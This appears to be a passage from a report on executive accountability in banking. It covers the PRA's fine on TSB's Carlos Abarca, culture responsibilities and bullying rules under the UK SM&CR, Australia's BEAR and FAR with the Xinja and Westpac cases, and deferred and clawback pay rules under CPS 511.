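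The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

### What Abarca should have asked

The PRA objected to how little Abarca did to check SABIS's assurance. It described SABIS's letter as, to some extent, a statement of "good intention or expectations" about unfinished work. Abarca knew that tests were outstanding, but he did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation before the board decided. He also did not find out whether SABIS had critically examined what its subcontractors told it or had just passed it on.

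He should also have asked months earlier whether SABIS could run the whole bank if it had struggled to run a few services. The PRA found that he should have ensured a formal reassessment of SABIS's ability and capacity, and considered the arrangement's risks as a whole.

In Abarca's favour, TSB had hired consultants who produced more than 40 reports, and its risk and audit teams had both given the board their opinions. The PRA accepted that he and the bank had always meant to migrate only when they were ready, and it found no dishonesty and no deliberate or reckless breach. But none of this established whether SABIS was ready, which Abarca was responsible for determining.

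The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption, but it did not claim that better questions would certainly have prevented the outage. The direct technical causes were problems with configuration, capacity and coding, and a more sceptical executive might have missed them too. The rule Abarca broke was about overseeing a supplier properly, so the PRA did not have to prove that doing so would have kept the bank's services running.

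### The fines and the legal route

The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the migration. It started from 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled early. The fine equalled about five and a half weeks of that income. The PRA decided it did not need to increase the penalty for deterrence.

TSB had already paid far more. In December 2022 the PRA fined the bank £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because it settled. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* puts the combined PRA and FCA penalty at £48.65 million and customer compensation at £32.7 million.

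The PRA brought the case under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, although the facts seem to fit the duty of responsibility closely. It did not explain this choice in the final notice. One possible reason is that the period of misconduct began on 7 March 2016, and the duty did not exist until May. The PRA may also have wanted to avoid proving TSB's breach again in a case against someone else. We can learn more from the case about reasonable steps than about how well the duty would hold up if an executive contested it.

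### Delegation to suppliers and subordinates

Senior managers may delegate work, and often have to. The PRA did not criticise Abarca for leaving the testing to SABIS or suggest that he should have checked the software himself. But it held that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that a contract that meets the regulator's rules does not excuse a manager from checking what the supplier actually does.

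The same standard applies to a supplier in the same corporate group. The PRA thought that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS because both belonged to the same parent. Executives may see such a supplier as a colleague and find it awkward to challenge when the parent company wants the project finished, but the bank's customers bear the same risk as they would with an outside supplier.

A manager can therefore rely on someone else's assurance only after considering its basis. This seems a fair standard for Abarca, who knew about the earlier faults and the unfinished tests. It would be harder to apply to an executive who had received a confident and complete report from a supplier with a good record. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal ruled on when such reliance is reasonable, and the notice gives only the regulator's view.

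The case also concerned his own act of vouching for the supplier to the board. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the case left open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by the people below them. Such a case would be a tougher test of the regime, because the manager might have signed nothing and the regulator would have to show what the manager should have noticed.

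## Making a named manager responsible for a firm's culture

Carlos Abarca's responsibilities at TSB had fairly clear limits, because they concerned a known supplier and a single migration. UK banks must also name people responsible for the bank's culture, which is much harder to define. Yet according to the FCA's *Culture in UK banking*, the main aim of the SM&CR is to drive cultural change.

### The two culture responsibilities

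The PRA rulebook divides culture into two prescribed responsibilities. Banks must give the first, "leading the development of the firm's culture by the governing body as a whole", to someone in a non-executive oversight role, usually the chair of the board. The second, "overseeing the adoption of the firm's culture" in daily management, usually goes to the chief executive. Roughly speaking, the chief executive makes sure that people behave the way the board, led by the chair, has decided they should.

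The chair is responsible for leading work that the whole board has to do, which is slightly odd. According to the PRA's *Culture*, a chapter of its guidance for boards, the board should maintain a culture of risk awareness and ethical behaviour, support it with incentives such as pay, and actively oversee it. A chair can't force directors to agree, but can put culture on the agenda and insist on seeing evidence of how staff behave.

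The chief executive has a different problem, because other people control some of the things that shape culture. Under the same rules, non-executives must take responsibility for overseeing pay policy and for the independence of the whistleblowing system. There are good reasons for this, since staff need a way to complain about the chief executive that the chief executive doesn't control. But if the bonus scheme rewards the wrong behaviour, at least two people are responsible and each can blame the other.

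Banks with assets of £250 million or less, credit unions and the UK branches of foreign banks don't have to assign either responsibility, because their shorter lists of required responsibilities leave out culture. A large overseas bank could therefore run a trading floor in London with nobody formally responsible for its culture, although the conduct rules would still apply to the people working there.

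### Answering for other people's habits

Keller and Kokkinis (2022) point out in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* that no single person can fully know or control a firm's culture. They use a model by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into visible behaviour, the values people profess, and underlying assumptions. Outsiders can observe the behaviour but have to guess at the assumptions. A large bank may also have a different culture in each division, with staff more loyal to their immediate boss than to the bank. When managers impose a change, people often adapt it to fit what they already believe.

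Keller and Kokkinis still think that leaders influence culture more than anyone else does. It therefore seems fair to judge a chief executive on how they used that influence, but not to blame them for every bad habit in the bank.

It is less clear what a manager responsible for a firm's culture should do. In 2019 the FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms, trade associations and regulators for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. Many senior managers were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their business and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation, and that it expected managers to reduce the risk of misconduct by, for example, "nurturing healthy cultures". That example doesn't help the person responsible for culture much, because it restates their job.

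The law also makes it hard to hold a manager responsible for culture. The duty of responsibility applies only if the bank has broken a rule, and a poor culture is not obviously a breach in itself. If a sales team misleads customers, a regulator would most naturally pursue the head of sales. To reach the chief executive through their responsibility for culture, it would have to argue that the breach also occurred in that much broader area. The regulator could avoid this difficulty by using the conduct rules instead.

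### What a chief executive could show

Suppose a bank's currency desk overcharges corporate clients for two years. The head of the desk shouts at junior staff who object, and several of them leave. The chief executive, who is responsible for the adoption of the firm's culture, didn't know about the overcharging. When the FCA investigates, the chief executive presents four kinds of evidence.

The first is speak-up data, which record how often staff raise concerns. The desk made eleven reports in the first year and two in the second. The chief executive took this as good news, but it could equally mean that people had become afraid to report. Keller and Kokkinis cite a 2018/19 survey by the Banking Standards Board in which over a quarter of respondents said they would worry about the consequences of raising a concern. Collecting the data was sensible, but a reasonable chief executive would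 also have asked why the number fell and what had happened to the people who made the eleven reports.

Promotion and pay decisions are better evidence, because they show what the chief executive was willing to give up. In the first year, the chief executive refused to promote a profitable trader who had ignored compliance staff, and told colleagues why, which would count in the chief executive's favour. But the head of the currency desk received a larger bonus in both years, and nobody asked how the desk treated its staff or clients. Employees on that desk would probably have concluded that how they treated people did not affect bonuses.

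The bank also surveyed its staff every year. Across the bank, 82% said they felt safe speaking up, and the chief executive reported this figure to the board. On the currency desk, 45% did. A survey only measures a problem, so running one does little to show that the chief executive tried to solve it. This survey weakens the defence, because the chief executive had the desk's figure on file. Keller and Kokkinis warn that firms can produce sophisticated charts about culture that have little to do with whether it has changed.

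The last item is a record of action on findings. Internal auditors had reported that the head of the desk was overruling compliance staff. The chief executive ordered training, and the bank marked the problem as solved once everyone had attended. Nobody checked whether the overruling had stopped. This resembles Abarca's mistake of accepting an assurance without checking the basis for it. The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* lists a similar failure as a breach, where a manager does not take reasonable steps to maintain an appropriate understanding of delegated work.

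The law firm Pinsent Masons advises managers to start by identifying their risks, for example by asking whether the firm is so hierarchical that bullying is more likely. It adds that reasonable steps will differ between senior managers because their teams differ. A chief executive who had identified risks this way might have looked at the currency desk separately instead of relying on a bank-wide average.

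The regulator would probably have a fairly strong case, mainly because of the survey and the audit. If neither had found problems, the chief executive would have had a decent defence, even though the desk would have behaved just as badly. So in practice, a person responsible for culture probably answers more for how they respond to evidence about people's habits than for the habits themselves.

### Bullying and harassment as conduct breaches

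Part of this responsibility has been easier to enforce since 1 September 2026, when the FCA's detailed guidance on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, harassment and violence, took effect. The guidance began as part of a 2023 consultation on diversity and inclusion, most of which the FCA abandoned in March 2025, according to its *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025).

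A separate rule took effect on the same day. It extends the conduct rules at firms other than banks to cover serious mistreatment of colleagues, and it affects about 37,000 firms, according to CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*. The conduct rules already covered such behaviour at banks, so for them the change mostly clarifies how the rules apply.

The law firm Doyle Clayton explains that the guidance covers violence, as well as conduct that violates someone's dignity or creates an intimidating, hostile or humiliating environment, whether or not the person intended that effect. Harassing a colleague can breach the rule on integrity or the rule on skill, care and diligence. Punishing a colleague for using the whistleblowing system can also breach the integrity rule.

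The conduct rules don't cover private life, and the FCA's *Non-Financial Misconduct (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) gives examples of the boundary. The rules generally cover an employee who abuses a colleague while working from home, but they don't cover one who abuses a family member during the same working day. They cover misconduct at a party the firm organises, but usually not at one an employee organises privately. A manager's private party might be covered, because direct reports may feel obliged to attend. Private behaviour can still affect whether someone is fit and proper to do their job, but firms don't have to monitor employees' private lives or social media, according to the FCA's *Non-financial misconduct in financial services*.

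The FCA's expectations of managers are probably the part of the rules that matters most for a bank's culture. A manager can breach the rules by not taking complaints seriously, by failing to take reasonable steps to make it safe to raise concerns, or by failing to intervene, where appropriate, in harassment they knew or should reasonably have known about. The FCA will consider whether the manager had the authority to act and whether the firm leaves such cases to its human resources department. A manager who acted reasonably has not breached the rules.

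Shouting by the head of the currency desk could be a breach if it was serious enough, and so could a deputy's decision to ignore it. The chief executive's responsibility for culture would not excuse either of them. The FCA says that a firm may make one senior manager responsible for the fair treatment of staff, but that this "does not absolve other managers". This helps answer the worry that people stop thinking about a problem once someone else is responsible for it.

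Firms mostly welcomed the guidance. Linklaters, another law firm, reports that 95% of the 79 respondents to the consultation wanted it. But Christine Braamskamp of the law firm Jenner & Block told the New Law Journal that the draft could place a "very significant personal burden" on senior managers to act in "potentially nebulous circumstances". The final guidance on managers' authority and reasonableness partly addresses this objection, but how far won't be clear until the FCA brings some cases.

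The FCA argues that bullying is a financial regulator's business because it can be a sign of wider problems. Its deputy chief executive, Sarah Pritchard, called unchallenged bullying "one of the reddest flags" about a firm's decision-making and risk management. This is plausible, since people who are afraid of their boss are unlikely to report a bad trade. But traders who treat one another well can still overcharge their clients. Keller and Kokkinis warned in 2022 that complying with the regime is not the same as having a good culture, and the new guidance makes it more tempting to confuse the two by giving firms something they can count.

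### Hickman's criticism and the regulators' answer

Hickman argued in a 2022 article that inconsistent messages and hesitant application were limiting the regime's effect on culture. The FCA's record seems to support the complaint about inconsistent messages. The regulator called cultural change the regime's main aim, but had dropped its review of bank culture shortly before the regime began. In 2019 it concluded that it was "not clear to what extent the regime has been linked to culture".

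The complaint about how the regime is applied mainly concerns enforcement. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, praises the regime's "clever simplicity" but notes that regulators had opened few investigations and imposed only one penalty, a fine on the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was a fraction of his yearly pay. Hickman thinks people tempted by large rewards to take excessive risks will not fear such a regulator. Small fines also give the FCA a financial reason to pursue companies instead, since they have more money and are less likely to take it personally. The PRA fined Abarca three months later, but the fine was less than six weeks' income and did little to weaken this argument.

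Regulators reply that they would rather prevent misconduct than punish it. Keller and Kokkinis quote a 2016 speech by Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, who said that the real measure of success was how quickly the regulator could detect problems and "nip them in the bud". Hickman accepts that a shortage of cases might mean the regime is working. Hickman and the legal scholar Alan Brener later investigated this through interviews. The number of cases can't show whether the regime works, because a timid regulator could also bring few cases.

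The FCA also promised in 2019 to strengthen the links between the regime and culture, and the guidance on bullying is one example. But Regulation Tomorrow reports that the government plans to repeal firms' statutory duty to train staff in the conduct rules, leaving any such requirement to the regulators. Under the October 2026 proposals, a firm that gave a junior trader a first written warning for bullying would also no longer have to report it, so firms could reasonably doubt how much the regulators want to know about such behaviour.

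### From a culture review to a named owner

The currency desk case against the chief executive most needed proof of what they knew, and a culture review could supply it. Suppose that a year before the scandal, FCA examiners had interviewed people on the desk, found that junior staff were afraid to question its head, and described this in a letter asking the chief executive for a response. After that date, the chief executive could not claim to be unaware of the staff's fear.

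If the overcharging continues, investigators can compare the letter with what the chief executive did next. Doyle Clayton expects the FCA to ask who knew about the behaviour, when they knew, and what happened then in cases of non-financial misconduct. A chief executive who replaced the head of the desk and checked that junior staff felt able to object would have a good defence even if some misconduct continued, but one who ordered another training course might not.

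The examiners' findings would have to be specific, because nobody can do much with an instruction to "improve challenge". The examiners would also need to match each problem to the right person. The chair is mainly responsible for a board that avoids disagreement, and the chief executive for a gap between the bank's stated values and the people it promotes.

Using reviews this way could make people less candid with examiners. Regulators could reduce this risk by punishing executives only for failing to act on a finding, and not for what the review uncovered. Directors could then admit to a problem without being punished for it, as long as they dealt with it. They might still hesitate, because once they admitted it they could be punished for not acting soon enough.

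Regulators already make this link, in a weaker form, in everyday supervision. According to *SMCR*, an article from the banking trade body UK Finance, the FCA uses its annual meetings with firms to ask five questions about conduct, which examine how senior managers are carrying out their responsibilities. A poor answer could lead the FCA to supervise a firm more closely without opening a formal case.

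No UK regulator appears to have publicly punished the person responsible for a bank's culture on the basis of a culture review. Keller and Kokkinis found that the cases up to early 2022 were about executives' own misconduct rather than a failure to manage others. The later case against Abarca was about a supplier, and the one against Hunter was about a set of transactions. Regulators rarely publish their letters to individual banks, so they may have used review findings to press named executives in private.

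## Australia's regime: obligations on banks and on executives

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) sets separate duties for banks and their senior executives, and enforces them differently. A court can fine a bank that breaks its duties. An executive who breaks theirs can lose part of their bonus and the right to hold a senior job in banking, but usually can't be fined. In the UK, by contrast, Carlos Abarca was fined.

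### From the BEAR to the FAR

The government announced the FAR's predecessor, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), in its May 2017 budget after a run of scandals at the large banks. Parliament passed it in February 2018, and it applied to large banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. According to APRA's *Banking Executive Accountability Regime*, BEAR covered only banks and similar deposit-takers, and APRA, which oversees the soundness of financial firms, ran it alone.

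By then a Royal Commission was already investigating misconduct across the financial sector. It reported in February 2019 and recommended extending rules modelled on the BEAR to every firm that APRA regulates, including insurers and the trustees of pension funds. It also wanted APRA to share the work with ASIC, the conduct regulator, so that the rules would protect customers as well as the banks' finances. The BEAR was less than a year old, so the commission made these recommendations because the design seemed sensible and could not have known whether it changed how executives behaved.

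The government took more than four years to legislate. The Treasury published a draft bill in July 2021, a dispute over personal fines delayed a later version, and the *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* became law in September 2023. The FAR replaced the BEAR for banks on 15 March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension trustees on 15 March 2025.

| | BEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Banks and other deposit-takers | Banks, insurers and pension trustees, plus licensed holding companies of banks and insurers |
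| Regulators | APRA | APRA and ASIC |
| Executives' obligations | Integrity and care; openness with APRA; reasonable steps to protect the bank's soundness | The same, owed to both regulators, plus reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of listed financial laws |
| Firms' obligations | Proper conduct; allocating responsibilities; deferring pay; notifying APRA | The same four areas, with notifications to both regulators |
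| Maximum fine on a firm | A$210 million for a large bank | The greatest of 50,000 penalty units, three times the benefit from the breach, or 10% of annual turnover (capped at 2.5 million penalty units) |
| Main consequences for individuals | Disqualification; loss of deferred pay | Disqualification; loss of deferred pay; a fine for involvement in the firm's breach |

A penalty unit is an amount of money that Australian law raises from time to time. Grant Thornton's *Unpacking the FAR Bill 2023* put 50,000 units at A$15.65 million and the cap on the turnover measure at A$782.5 million.

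### Accountable persons

The FAR's equivalent of a UK senior manager is an "accountable person". The main test is whether someone's position gives them "actual or effective senior executive responsibility" for running the firm or a significant part of it. The position can be in the firm or its parent company, so an executive at the parent can qualify without a job title at the bank. Anyone who holds a responsibility or position listed in the minister's rules is also an accountable person. The regime includes non-executive directors.

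A firm's accountable persons must together cover every part of its business, and a firm that leaves a gap has broken the law. This is stricter than checking a list of named responsibilities. In the earlier example, no executive at a UK bank was responsible for testing the software that screened payments. An Australian bank with the same gap could be in breach before the software failed.

APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a draft revision of their guidance, lets each firm decide how many accountable persons to have. The regulators warn that registering many junior people could dilute accountability, while naming very few could concentrate it in executives who don't really control everything assigned to them.

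To register an accountable person, the firm submits an application and declares, usually through the chair of a board committee, that it considers the candidate suitable. The regulators' approval is not required, and if the application is complete, registration follows automatically after 21 days. Someone who fills an unexpected vacancy can serve for 90 days without registration. The UK's October 2026 proposals would move some senior roles towards a similar system.

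### Statements and maps

Larger firms must also give the regulators an accountability statement for each accountable person and an accountability map. For banks, the threshold is A$20 billion in assets. The statement sets out which parts of the business the person answers for. The person must sign it, and the regulators expect them to help write it. The map shows how responsibilities fit together across the firm and whom each person reports to.

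Both should describe how the firm works in practice. The regulators treat a change from "ensure" to "oversight" in someone's statement as probably material, which means the firm must report it within 30 days. The difference could matter a great deal after a failure, because an executive who must "ensure" that a system works has a harder job than one who only oversees it.

Smaller firms must still allocate responsibility for everything they do, but they do not have to submit accountability statements or maps. The regulators only encourage them to keep records. An investigator looking into a small bank may therefore have to work out who was in charge from whatever the bank wrote down, which is the difficulty these regimes were supposed to remove.

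### The executive's obligations

In carrying out their responsibilities, an accountable person must:

- behave honestly and do the job competently and carefully
- be open with the regulators and cooperate with them
- take reasonable steps to prevent anything likely to harm the firm's prudential standing or reputation (broadly, its financial soundness and how others see it)
- take reasonable steps to prevent a material breach by the firm of certain financial laws.

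The FAR added the fourth duty. It gives ASIC much broader grounds for action, because a bank can mistreat customers for years without endangering its own finances.

Unlike the UK duty of responsibility, these duties do not require the regulator to show first that the firm broke a rule. For example, an executive can breach the third duty by ignoring a danger to the bank's finances that never materialises. In this respect the Australian duties are closer to the UK's conduct rules.

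The FAR Act partly defines reasonable steps. They include having appropriate governance, controls and risk management; safeguarding against inappropriate delegation; having procedures for finding and fixing problems; and responding appropriately to actual or suspected breaches of the rules. This list describes what should exist in the executive's part of the business, whereas the PRA's guidance mostly lists things to consider about the individual, such as how long they had been in the job. The Australian list is easier to turn into a checklist, though an executive still has to show that the controls were appropriate and not just that they existed.

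Australia is also stricter than the UK about shared jobs. When two accountable persons have the same responsibility, each owes the full set of duties "as if it were solely that person's responsibility". In the UK, the PRA may take account of how two co-heads divided their work. An Australian co-head could presumably still argue that relying on a competent colleague was a reasonable step, but not that the problem was solely the colleague's responsibility.

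### The firm's obligations

The firm has its own versions of the first three duties, but it only has to take reasonable steps to meet them. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that each accountable person meets their own duties and that important subsidiaries follow the same standards. If a chief risk officer neglects the job and the board does nothing, both the officer and the bank may be in breach.

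The bank also has obligations that only a firm could carry out. It must defer part of its executives' bonuses and cut them if the executives fail in their duties. It must also tell the regulators within 30 days when an accountable person leaves, when it dismisses or suspends one for a breach, and when it has reasonable grounds to believe that one has broken their obligations. This reporting duty should help regulators find cases, but it also gives the bank a reason to decide that a doubtful case was not a breach, especially since reporting an executive may draw attention to the bank's own failings.

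The regulators can direct a firm to reassign an executive's responsibilities. *FAR horizon*, an enforcement guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes this as a measure for exceptional circumstances. This power could be useful where an executive can't handle their responsibilities but has done nothing that deserves a ban.

### Whether an executive can be fined

Summaries of the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) can seem to disagree about whether accountable persons face civil penalties. Grant Thornton says they face none for breaching their own obligations, except where they are involved in the firm's breach. Gadens, a law firm, argues that in practice this exception extends civil penalties to accountable persons and other employees. The regulators' guidance refers to a maximum penalty for an accountable person but does not explain when it applies.

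The Act makes a firm liable to a civil penalty for breaking its obligations, but contains no equivalent for an accountable person who breaks theirs. Section 81 separately bans anyone from helping to bring about a firm's breach, inducing it, or being "knowingly concerned" in it. According to a note to section 83, this is the only civil penalty provision in the Act that an individual can contravene. The maximum penalty is 5,000 penalty units (about A$1.57 million at the 2023 rate) or three times the benefit, whichever is greater.

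Suppose a bank breaks its obligations by hiding losses from APRA. One executive helped to hide them, and another was responsible for the figures but never checked them. The regulators could ask a court to fine the first executive for involvement in the breach. The second probably did not know enough to be "knowingly concerned", and the usual rule that a regulator need not prove a person's state of mind does not apply to section 81. But the second executive failed to show due care, so the regulators could disqualify them, and the bank would have to cut their deferred bonus.

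Ignorance can therefore protect an Australian executive from a fine, much as it protected UK bankers behind the "accountability firewall", but the executive can still lose their career. For a well-paid executive in their forties, an eight-year ban may be much worse than a fine, though someone about to retire would probably prefer the ban.

### The dispute over personal fines

The government deliberately left out personal fines for carelessness. Treasury's *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2021* (2021), the explanatory material for the draft bill, described disqualification as the way the regime would directly regulate individuals' conduct. According to Bright Law's *Financial Sector Reform package delayed*, the Greens, whose votes mattered in the Senate, proposed amending clause 18 so that any accountable person who broke an obligation would face a civil penalty. The government postponed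 the 2022 bill to 2023 to consult on the idea. Clause 18 became section 18 of the Act without the amendment.

Personal fines would have let regulators respond to moderate failings. A ban can be too harsh for a single careless decision, so a regulator whose main sanction against individuals is a ban may do nothing about many lesser breaches. Supporters of the final version could answer that the bank has to cut the executive's bonus in such cases, but that leaves the first decision to the bank, which may not want to admit that anything went wrong.

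### The Xinja disqualifications

APRA first used the FAR against individuals in 2025, over events at Xinja, a small bank that had returned its deposits and given up its licence in 2021. Between May and August 2020, Xinja raised money from three investors and told APRA that the money counted as the highest-quality capital, which absorbs losses because the bank never has to pay it back. But Xinja had also signed side agreements that disqualified the money. APRA didn't know about them, so Xinja looked safer than it was.

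APRA (2025) disqualified Craig Swanger, a non-executive director, for 10 years and Eric Wilson, the former chief executive, for eight. It found that Swanger knew the money did not qualify and had removed content that revealed the problem from documents he knew would go to investigators. Its case against Wilson was that he knew or should have known about the problem, did not make sure that APRA heard of it, and did not set up adequate procedures to stop the misreporting. It did not find that Wilson had been dishonest.

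In May 2026, APRA (2026) disqualified Xinja's former chair, Lindley Edwards, for six years, again without any finding of dishonesty. APRA said Edwards had "inappropriately relied on others". This resembles the PRA's criticism of Abarca and suggests a chair can be barred from such jobs for failing to ask enough questions.

All three had breached the BEAR, which was in force in 2020, and APRA used its power under the FAR to disqualify them. It did not need a court order, although people it disqualifies can ask it to reconsider and then go to a tribunal. APRA began investigating in May 2021, but the first two bans did not take effect until March 2025. They apply only to banks and related companies, not to insurers or pension trustees.

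### The Westpac investigation

Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, agreed in 2020 to pay a A$1.3 billion penalty for 23 million breaches of anti-money laundering law. APRA had opened an investigation in December 2019 that covered possible breaches of the BEAR, and later passed some of its powers to ASIC to avoid duplicating work. APRA closed the case in March 2021, saying it had found no evidence of breaches of the BEAR or of wider banking law (APRA 2021).

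In *Westpac executives escape AML liability*, Coburn called the bank "too big for BEAR accountability" and complained that nobody had answered for serious failures. The result looks odd beside Xinja, but the BEAR covered Westpac only from July 2018, and the allegations went back to 2013. Westpac's failings were also spread across a huge organisation, whereas Xinja's concerned three deals and a handful of people. APRA published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to tell whether the evidence was weak or the regulator was cautious.

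The FAR might not change the outcome. The new fourth duty does not name the anti-money laundering statute among the laws it lists, so a regulator might have to argue that the statute falls within the broader category of "financial services law".

APRA did use named responsibility in another way. Westpac signed a legally enforceable undertaking to fix weaknesses APRA had found in its culture, governance and accountability. APRA required the bank to make specific executives and directors responsible for each part of the plan. The financial pressure fell on the bank, which had to hold up to A$1 billion in extra capital until it finished the plan. APRA removed the last A$500 million of this requirement in October 2025.

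### The 2026 changes

In June 2026, APRA and ASIC announced plans to reduce the FAR's paperwork. The final changes took effect on 13 November, earlier than planned. They affect about 4,500 accountable people, according to *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

Firms no longer have to report which accountable persons handle each "key function", an area of the business that the regulators considered especially important. This information helped regulators check for gaps but did not create new responsibilities. APRA's *Consultation on streamlining FAR administration* (2026) argues that it was not needed to identify who was accountable for what.

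Maps also no longer have to show who reports to each accountable person, although they must still show whom that person reports to. The regulators expect this to halve the number of updates. Gilbert + Tobin says changes in direct reports were among the most common reasons for updating a map, often when accountability had not changed. The lost information seems minor compared with the work saved.

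The regulators had also planned to raise the threshold for reporting changes in accountability, but left that out of the August consultation. Some firms asked for clearer thresholds anyway. The regulators said such ideas could inform later reforms, according to *Australia's ASIC and APRA simplify FAR reporting requirements* (Umesh, 2026).

The government's proposed changes to the Act could matter more. APRA says firms would have longer to register accountable persons and would provide statements and maps only on request. If a regulator asks for a statement only after a scandal, it will need a way to check that the firm hasn't rewritten it, such as a rule that firms keep every dated version. The Treasury has yet to consult on the details.

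## Pay that is deferred, and cut when risks go wrong

Cutting pay is usually the quickest way to punish an Australian bank executive, because the bank's board can do it without going to court. A ban can take years, as it did in the Xinja case. The board has to decide on bonuses every year, and it can withhold one for bad risk management even if nobody broke the law.

Bad loans and mis-sold products can take years to come to light, by which time an executive who received each bonus in full may have spent it and left. Australian rules therefore require banks to hold back part of their executives' variable pay, so that the bank can still refuse to pay it. Variable pay means bonuses, share awards and anything else that depends on meeting objectives or staying in the job.

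### How much banks must defer

The FAR requires every bank, whatever its size, to defer at least 40% of each accountable person's variable pay for at least four years. The bank can't release that 40% in instalments during the deferral period. The rule does not apply if the deferred amount would be less than A$50,000, which at 40% exempts anyone with variable pay below A$125,000. People who fill an unexpected vacancy without registration are also exempt. The BEAR already required smaller banks to defer the same share for the same period, according to Guerdon Associates' *APRA releases revised draft remuneration regulation for banks, insurers and superannuation funds*.

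Since January 2023, large banks, generally those with more than A$20 billion in assets, have also had to follow CPS 511, APRA's standard on pay. CPS 511 is stricter than the FAR on chief executives, and it also covers "highly paid material risk-takers". These are people, such as some traders, who earn at least A$1 million a year and whose work could seriously affect the bank.

The figures below come from APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 511 Remuneration* (2023) and the 2026 draft guidance by APRA and ASIC, whose appendix compares the two sets of rules.

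| Who | Rule | Minimum share deferred | Minimum period | When payment can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable persons at any bank | FAR | 40% | Four years | After four years |
| Chief executive of a large bank | CPS 511 | 60% | Six years | In instalments after four years |
| Other senior managers and executive directors of a large bank | CPS 511 | 40% | Five years | In instalments after four years |
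| Highly paid risk-takers at a large bank | CPS 511 | 40% | Four years | In instalments after two years |

The deferral period normally starts at the beginning of the year in which the executive earns the bonus, so a four-year deferral means waiting about three years after the award.

CPS 511 also blocks some ways around deferral. Executives who leave can't collect their deferred pay early unless they die or become seriously ill or disabled. The bank may not insure executives against a cut to their deferred pay, and executives may not hedge their deferred shares, for example by buying a contract that pays out if the share price falls.

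A bank could avoid much of this by paying higher salaries and smaller bonuses. APRA's *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026) accepts that some firms may choose to offer no variable pay, but it says a bank that has cut someone's bonus should not make up for it with a higher salary.

### From a 50% cap to "material weight"

Deferral affects when executives receive their bonuses, but they also need a reason to care about risk while earning them. In 2019 APRA proposed that financial measures, such as profit and share price, make up no more than 50% of the criteria for variable pay. The draft was tougher than the final standard in other ways too. According to *APRA remuneration standard*, a summary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the draft would have deferred some chief executives' pay for up to seven years and let banks recover pay for up to four years after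 paying it.

Banking Day's *Remuneration financial performance not enough* reports that firms strongly opposed the cap, arguing that it was too prescriptive and limited how they could design pay. APRA dropped the cap, and its final standard instead requires large banks to give "material weight" to non-financial measures in every component of performance-related pay, so none can depend entirely on profitability or the share price.

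APRA has never set a figure for "material". Its guide suggests that boards set their own minimum or range and check whether strong financial results could outweigh everything else. A supervisor who thinks a bank's weighting is too low therefore has no fixed figure to cite.

Under this rule, the large bank ANZ raised the weight of financial measures in its executive scorecards from 40% to 50% for 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). APRA's abandoned cap would probably have allowed that too. The rest of the group scorecard included commercial goals, such as winning more customers for the ANZ Plus banking service and integrating a bank it had bought. Only 15% was for projects to improve the management of non-financial risk.

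However, ANZ's board can adjust the whole score up or down for risk. An executive could lose much more than 15% of a bonus over a serious failure, or nothing if the board chose to overlook it. The split between financial and non-financial measures is a poor guide to which is more likely.

### When a bank must cut pay

A board can reduce an executive's variable pay in three ways. An in-period adjustment lowers the current year's bonus, malus cuts deferred pay that has not yet been paid out, and clawback recovers money the executive has already received. Under CPS 511, a large bank must be able to claw back pay from senior managers, executive directors and highly paid risk-takers for at least two years after payment, even if they have left.

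The bank must take reasonable steps to cut pay if any of these things happen:

- someone's misconduct does serious harm
- the bank manages a risk very badly, whether or not the risk is a financial one
- someone seriously breaches their duties on accountability, compliance or fitness for the job
- the information used to set the pay turns out to be badly wrong
- customers, or others who deal with the bank, suffer serious harm.

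The cut must be proportionate to the severity of the problem and can reduce variable pay to zero. If someone is under investigation for any of these things, their variable pay can't vest until the investigation closes. Under the FAR, the bank must also tell the regulators when it cuts an accountable person's pay for breaching their obligations.

Some of these triggers do not mention personal fault. Serious harm to customers is enough to make the board consider a cut, whereas the UK's duty of responsibility applies only if a manager failed to take reasonable steps. The individual's part in the failure still affects the size of the cut, and APRA counts inaction too. In its guide, APRA also warns boards not to wait until a problem becomes public or excuse a bad outcome because the executive meant well.

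Clawback is the hardest of the three to use, since the bank may have to sue someone who has already paid tax on the money or spent it. ANZ reserves it for the most serious issues, according to its *CPS 511 Remuneration Disclosure* (2025).

### A worked example

Suppose a large bank awards its chief executive A$2 million of variable pay for work in year one. The bank must defer at least 60% of this, or A$1.2 million. Under APRA's example of a schedule that meets the rules, the chief executive would receive A$800,000 (40%) in year one and A$400,000 (20%) in each of years four, five and six.

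The table assumes that the bank pays at the end of each year and can claw back pay only for the two-year minimum. The middle three columns show the position during the year, before that year's payment.

| Year | Unpaid, so the board can cut it | Paid, but open to clawback | Out of reach | Paid at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$2.0m (not yet awarded) | 0 | 0 | A$0.8m |
| 2 | A$1.2m | A$0.8m | 0 | 0 |
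| 3 | A$1.2m | A$0.8m | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A$1.2m | 0 | A$0.8m | A$0.4m |
| 5 | A$0.8m | A$0.4m | A$0.8m | A$0.4m |
| 6 | A$0.4m | A$0.8m | A$0.8m | A$0.4m |
| 7 | 0 | A$0.8m | A$1.2m | 0 |
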